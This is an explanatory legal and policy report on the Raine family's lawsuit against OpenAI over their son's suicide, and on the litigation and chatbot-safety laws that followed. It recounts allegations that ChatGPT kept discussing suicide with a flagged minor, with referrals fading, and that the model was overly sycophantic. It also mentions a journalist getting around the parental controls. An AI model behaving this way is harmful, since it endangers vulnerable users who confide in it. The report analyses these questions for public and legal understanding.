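Comparative fault reduces damages without defeating the claim, and in California it applies to strict liability as well as negligence. Jurors assign each person a percentage of the responsibility. They would judge Adam against a reasonably careful child of his age and experience. Since 1986, each defendant has paid only its own share of non-economic losses, such as the loss of a child's love and companionship. If jurors valued that loss at $10 million and assigned 60% of the responsibility to OpenAI, 25% to Adam and 15% to somebody else, OpenAI would owe $6 million for it. This gives the company a reason to bring up the people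 Adam said he had approached, even if it cannot show that any of them caused his death. Courts in some other states have refused to reduce damages for a suicide when the defendant, such as a hospital, had a duty to prevent it, but it is far from clear that OpenAI had such a duty.

### The flags and the referrals

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence, and the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

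Both sides' figures can be accurate, because the flags are a classifier's scores for what Adam wrote, while the referrals are part of ChatGPT's replies. A single reply could recommend a helpline and then continue discussing the same subject. Subtracting the referrals from the flags would not show how many flagged messages went without a referral, because ChatGPT may have given some referrals in response to messages the classifier missed.

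| | What it would help to prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 377 flagged messages | OpenAI's software could detect the danger, and a response triggered by it was feasible | Whether any person at OpenAI knew about Adam, and whether a different response would have saved him |
| More than 100 referrals | The safeguards worked at least some of the time, and Adam received advice to get help | What else ChatGPT said in the same conversations, and whether it undid the advice |

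The referrals could also hurt OpenAI. A model that recommends crisis help 100 times has evidently responded to signs of a crisis 100 times, which makes it harder to explain why the conversations continued. The Raines' weak point is punitive damages, which require conscious disregard of a danger. To show that, they need something closer to human knowledge than an automated score. The order of events in the transcripts will probably matter more than the total number of referrals or flags. If referrals became rarer as the flags multiplied, that would support the Raines' account of safeguards failing in long conversations, while OpenAI's account would be stronger if the model kept making firm, regular referrals up to the last day.

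### The two design-defect tests

The flags also show how California's two tests for a design defect would work. The alleged defect is that OpenAI's system flagged messages about self-harm while ChatGPT continued the conversation.

Under the consumer-expectations test, the Raines would argue that no parent expects a homework assistant to keep discussing suicide with a 16-year-old after OpenAI's own software has flagged his messages as dangerous. OpenAI would probably say that ordinary people have no settled expectations about moderation software they never see. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how a car's wheel assembly behaved in a collision, the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where jurors can tell from everyday experience how safe a product should be. A judge could reasonably rule either way on whether the test applies, because the claim involves both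 an ordinary conversation and technical moderation software.

The risk-benefit test suits the Raines better in one respect. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost with it.

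The harm could not have been more serious, and the Raines have a plausible alternative, which is to end the conversation automatically. The original complaint says that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, and stopped there. OpenAI could reply that cutting off a person in despair may leave him more alone, and that classifiers make mistakes. By the complaint's figures, the classifier gave 196 of the 377 flagged messages a confidence score of 50% or less. The petition for coordination, which the San Francisco Superior Court attached to its order, implies that ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users in March 2025. If an automatic stop wrongly interrupted one user in a thousand, it would cut off half a million people a week, some of them in distress.

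That is a serious objection to ending the conversation at every flag, but a much weaker one to a narrower design. OpenAI could have acted only on the 23 messages that scored above 90%, or on a run of flags from the same account, and it could have sent an alert instead of ending the chat. OpenAI has since added parental controls that notify parents. California allows evidence of later safety improvements in strict liability cases, though not to prove negligence, so the Raines could use the new controls to show that alerts were feasible. They would also have to show that OpenAI could have built the alerts before April 2025.

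National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) suggests that chatbot output may fit poorly with design-defect law, including the search for a safer alternative design. This is a problem for an allegation that GPT-4o was too sympathetic, since nobody can easily specify the right amount of sympathy. It is much less of a problem for a rule that triggers an alert at a certain score. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that one OpenAI developer called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". This may also help the Raines, though a general remark about the model is weak evidence of what it did to Adam.

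### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 protects a social network from most suits over what its users post, because the posts come from "another information content provider". This protection applies less clearly to ChatGPT's replies because OpenAI's own model composes them. OpenAI could argue that the replies derive from other people's writing in the training data and from the user's prompts. But a company can be a content provider if it is even partly responsible for developing the content, and OpenAI seems at least partly responsible for new sentences its model writes. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text goes beyond what the statute protects, although a remark at a hearing has no legal force.

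Garcia's case offers no guidance on Section 230, because Conway's order did not rule on it. Particle.news's partial list of OpenAI's defences does not mention the First Amendment, so it is unclear whether the company's answer raises free speech. If OpenAI relies on both Section 230 and the First Amendment, it will have to explain how ChatGPT's replies can be somebody else's information under the statute and also its own protected expression under the Constitution.

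The most relevant California ruling so far is *Social Media Cases* (2023), in which Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court decided a demurrer in a large group of suits over social media's harm to young users. She held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment blocked a negligence claim about the design of the platforms. But she rejected the strict product liability claims because she did not think that doctrine suited social media. Her ruling doesn't bind a judge in San Francisco, and a chatbot that writes its own messages is different from a platform that displays other people's. Still, her reasoning could hurt the Raines, whose first two causes of action are both strict liability claims. If a judge followed Kuhl, their case would rest mainly on negligence, and they could no longer rely on *Barker*, which puts the burden of proof on the maker.

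### Twelve cases before one judge

California courts can assign similar lawsuits from different counties to a single judge through a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP). Seven other plaintiffs or families petitioned for this in November 2025 and included Raine as the eighth case. They told the court that they expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case, that the cases would involve terabytes of data, and that separate judges might contradict one another. OpenAI filed a brief in support. The Raines opposed the petition, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son.

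Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026, after a hearing on 30 January. His order covers twelve cases, now called JCCP 5431. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported thirteen, probably because it counted a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton. Murphy left that suit out for lack of proof that she had given proper notice.

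Murphy also stayed all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over. Until then, the parties could not file motions over evidence or proceed with challenges to the complaints, but they still had to discuss outstanding requests for evidence in good faith. OpenAI had already requested a stay, due to be heard on 19 February, and the order made that request unnecessary.

One judge now controls the timetable for the coordinated cases and can decide common questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, for everyone at once. The cases are not a class action, so the Raines keep their own claims, evidence about Adam and damages. Plaintiffs can share the cost of obtaining OpenAI's records, which helps considerably against a company of its size. In return, the family loses some control over its case. For example, the judge could send another case to trial first, although theirs was the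 oldest.

The cases also differ in ways that could hurt the Raines. Five of the first eight concern deaths, and only two of the people who died were minors, Adam and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, according to the petition's breakdown in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The other four death cases plead negligence per se under California's law against encouraging suicide. The Raines use that law only for their unfair-competition claim. A causation ruling in the case of a 48-year-old man might rest on facts quite unlike Adam's and still influence how the judge approaches the Raines' case. Any appeal will go to the First Appellate District, and a published decision there would bind trial courts throughout California.

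### The position in December 2026

Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the coordinated cases. In August 2026 he approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they didn't. By then the litigation also included claims against Microsoft.

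No court has ruled on the merits of the Raines' case. Mondaq's 2026 legal commentary *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court has not resolved duty, defect or causation. As of early December, the public record appears to contain no demurrer ruling, trial date or settlement in the case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, still describes the families as learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

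Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report four more private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The Raines' own lawyers have also sued OpenAI over a mass shooting. According to Edelson PC (2026), those complaints allege that the company did nothing when the shooter opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. These suits test the argument about Adam's flagged messages in a case where the danger was to other people.

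One related case will go ahead separately in federal court. Emily Lyons sued OpenAI in December 2025 after a man killed his mother and then himself, the same deaths that led to First County Bank's suit. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause her case because of the state proceedings. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he refused in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve hers. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. A federal judge may now rule on some of the disputed questions before Schulman does.

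State governments have sued as well. Florida, which sued in June 2026, seeks to hold Altman personally liable for what its Attorney General calls "reckless and willful conduct". On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. The suits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. A claim about misleading the public depends largely on what OpenAI said and knew, so the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, as the Raines must.

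## The parents' joint campaign for chatbot laws

Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI and with Garcia's case still pending. Matthew also spoke for his wife, Maria. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists him as the family's only witness, though some accounts say both Raines testified and date the hearing a day earlier. A third parent testified as Jane Doe about her son's use of Character.AI. Josh Hawley, the Republican chair, said he had invited company representatives, but none came.

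### What the parents told the Senate

The written *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) largely repeated her complaint's allegations that Character Technologies had designed its chatbots to win children's trust and that Google had knowingly helped. Garcia also objected to the company's claim, made during the lawsuit, that messages Sewell wrote in his last minutes were trade secrets. Because of that claim, she had not read them, though her lawyers had.

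She asked Congress to:

- protect state product liability and consumer protection law, so that companies and investors can be held liable;
- ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children;
- require age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age), safety testing and crisis protocols;
- give parents access to their children's data;
- make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children through AI products;
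- keep investigating the industry.

The first request mattered most to her case, since a federal law overriding state liability rules could have ended it. The First Amendment request is the hardest for Congress to grant, because a statute cannot narrow a constitutional right and judges would still decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

Raine's *Written Testimony* (2025) focused on GPT-4o and OpenAI's decisions about it. He repeated the allegation that the company had cut safety testing from months to a week. He also said that OpenAI's systems flagged messages like Adam's but that the company called neither parents nor the authorities. His "one request" was that OpenAI and Sam Altman guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw GPT-4o. No company could honestly give that guarantee for a general-purpose chatbot, so in practice he was asking for withdrawal, and asking OpenAI more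 than Congress. His written answers to senators in October, *Questions for the Record* (2025), were more specific about legislation and called for mandatory safety testing, transparency and "real penalties".

Those answers are also relevant to the dispute over crisis referrals, because Raine told the senators that the warnings never stopped a conversation and that over time they "stopped appearing altogether". This is the father's interpretation of records that no court has tested yet.

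The two parents differed mainly over age. When Senator Katie Britt asked each witness for the one change that would help most, Garcia said that nobody under 18 should have access to chatbots and that companies should verify ages properly. Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said he wouldn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to Adam. He wanted the model itself to refuse such conversations, and pointed out that it already shut down some politically sensitive ones. Later in the hearing he also questioned why young people need AI companionship at all, so the difference between the two was small. Both opposed barring the states from regulating AI.

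### The foundations and the first California bills

Each family also has a foundation. Matthew Raine testified as co-founder of the Adam Raine Foundation. The Raines first meant it to help other bereaved families with funeral costs, but turned to warning people about AI after they read Adam's chats. Garcia founded the Blessed Mother Family Foundation. Neither foundation has much of a public record, and the parents' influence is easier to trace through their appearances and statements.

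In California, Garcia campaigned for SB 243 alongside its author, State Senator Steve Padilla. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines broadly enough to include a general assistant that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have procedures to prevent suicide and self-harm content and must refer users to crisis services, as Wong and Christopher (2025) reported in *Gov. Newsom signs AI safety bill aimed at protecting children from chatbots*. Operators must also tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours and keep sexually explicit material from them. People who can show that a violation injured them have a limited right to sue, according to TechInformed.

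Some technology companies resisted the bill, but OpenAI praised the signing, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. OpenAI says that ChatGPT was already sending Adam to crisis services, so the company had little reason to object to the referral rule, and that rule alone might have changed little in his case.

A stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual interactions. On 6 October 2025 the Raines and 153 other bereaved parents urged Newsom to sign two bills, one of them on chatbots, according to Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids' Online Safety* (2025). The chatbot bill was almost certainly AB 1064, since Common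 Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored it.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 a week later. He said he supported its aim but feared that such broad restrictions would keep minors off these tools entirely. The fear was reasonable, because users can get a language model to say almost anything, and few companies could promise that theirs was not foreseeably capable of harm. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had also opposed the bill, according to The Mercury News (2026).

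### Adam's Law

The Raines had more success in 2026. In April, Maria Raine, a therapist, went to Sacramento to support two new bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023. "No one was notified," she said of Adam's messages, according to Wolffe. The Sacramento Bee described broad industry opposition to both bills. SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it as Adam's Law on 10 September 2026 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the next year or later, so companies probably do not have to comply yet. It is unclear what became of AB 2023.

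*A Victory for Children*, published by Senator Padilla's office just before the signing, sets out the main provisions. Companies must assess a companion chatbot's risks before releasing it and submit to independent audits, with the findings going to the state's Attorney General. They must notify a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or when they know that a child has self-harmed. Minors' accounts start with time limits, no notifications and limited memory across conversations, and only a parent can change those settings. Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against certain outputs, including self-harm content, romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child from family and friends.

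Much of this matches what the Raines are asking the San Francisco court to order, including age checks, alerts to parents and independent audits. The law also restricts the features they blame for Adam's dependence on ChatGPT, such as memory and sycophancy. The ban on romantic role-play fits Sewell's case better than Adam's. Families can sue over harmful outputs and over failures in crisis referrals, parental notice and default settings. Padilla's summary does not mention a private right to sue over the audits or risk assessments.

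### The federal bills

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and make every chatbot disclose that it is not human and has no professional credentials. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office. The vote was 22 to 0, and Hawley complained of a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", as quoted in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* (2026). The full Senate appears not to have voted on it since.

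In *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved by Senate Judiciary*, published by his office, Senator Blumenthal said the bill "directly resulted" from work that included the hearing with Raine, Garcia and the third mother. This statement from a sponsor does not show that either parent endorsed the text. The bill's ban on companions matches what Garcia asked for at the hearing. The ban fits the Raines' case less well because a company could argue that a homework assistant is not a companion, but the provisions on encouraging self-harm would cover ChatGPT either way.

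At the hearing, Senator Richard Durbin previewed the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies under federal law for harm their systems cause. "If you put a price on this conduct, it'll change," he said. He introduced the bill with Hawley later that month. It does not appear to have become law, and neither parent's position on it is clear. It would meet Garcia's first request only if it still allowed claims under state law.

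Both bills compete with broader proposals. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, but differences with the Senate left the package's future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports.

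### What the companies changed for minors

OpenAI announced plans for parental controls on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. Its post referred to recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises but did not name Adam. On the morning of the Senate hearing, Altman published an article on teenagers' safety, and Hawley remarked on the timing. OpenAI released the controls on 29 September. They let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Raine was unimpressed and told senators that a *Washington Post* writer had got around the controls within minutes.

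In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which estimates from an account's activity whether the user is under 18 and applies stricter settings if so. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, five months after Raine had asked it to, but said it did so because nearly all users had moved to newer models.

Character.AI began making changes earlier, in October 2024, as Garcia's suit became public. It announced stronger filters for minors, a prompt directing users to a crisis line and a notice after an hour of use. A separate model for teenagers followed in December. On 29 October 2025, the day after the senators introduced the GUARD Act, the company said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. This ban went further than anything OpenAI did and came close to what Garcia had requested six weeks before. The company attributed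 the decision to news reports and questions from regulators about teenagers' use of chatbots, not to Garcia's lawsuit.

The timing makes it plausible that the suits and the hearing pushed both companies to make these changes, but neither company has said so. A company facing trial has good reason not to, since a plaintiff could quote the statement as an admission. The clearest link to litigation is Garcia's settlement, which reportedly included a promise of new features for minors.

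### What a statute could add

A settlement binds only the companies that sign it, and they can keep its terms private. A verdict compensates one family after a death, and only if that family proves causation. Adam's Law will apply to companies nobody has sued, and it requires risk assessments before anyone is hurt. Regulators can enforce rules like these without showing that a chatbot caused a particular suicide. Legislation could also resolve Garcia's complaint about Sewell's last messages for every parent, whereas a court would normally rule only on the records in dispute. Adam's Law is unlikely to help the Raines recover damages, because a new statute would not ordinarily change the law that governs Adam's death.

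Companies can also weaken a bill while lawmakers are writing it. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found that technology companies were seeking wording in state bills that would exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general-purpose assistants, for instance, could cover the kind of product Adam used.

### Privacy, age checks and free expression

The first objection to these laws concerns age checks. Eichen and Leong explain that Adam's Law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. Adults would have to reveal something about their age or accept a restricted chatbot. Supporters of the GUARD Act say that age verification can be "privacy-preserving", according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. Under a 2025 California law, a device's operating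 system or app store will send the chatbot company an age bracket rather than a birth date or identity document. This reveals much less about the user, but it relies on the age that someone entered when setting up the device, so a determined teenager may be able to get around it.

Parental alerts raise another privacy problem, because some teenagers tell a chatbot about abuse or conflict at home. Adam's Law partly addresses this by limiting alerts to actual self-harm and credible, imminent threats of it. Much of what the Raines say Adam wrote would still have qualified for an alert.

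In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that many bills copy measures that failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. She also warns that the nearly 100 state bills introduced so far could leave companies with conflicting rules. She prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The Raines would accept most of these measures, but not as a substitute for a safe model, because they thought ChatGPT was a study tool and had no reason to turn on parental controls. Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticised the ruling in Garcia's case, told The Mercury News that limits could hurt children who already rely on chatbots.

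The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the GUARD Act's language too broad. Supporters reply that they are regulating a product's design, not opinions. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association argued at the hearing that the problem was programming that keeps children engaged and tricks them into believing a chatbot is human: "It's not the content." Like the similar distinction Judge Conway drew in Garcia's case, this argument works better for some features than for others. It suits time limits, memory settings and audits, but not the part of Adam's Law on excessive flattery.

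Supporters can also cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The decision helps them defend rules against sexual role-play with minors, but it helps less with age checks on a general assistant, because most of what such an assistant writes is lawful for a child to read.
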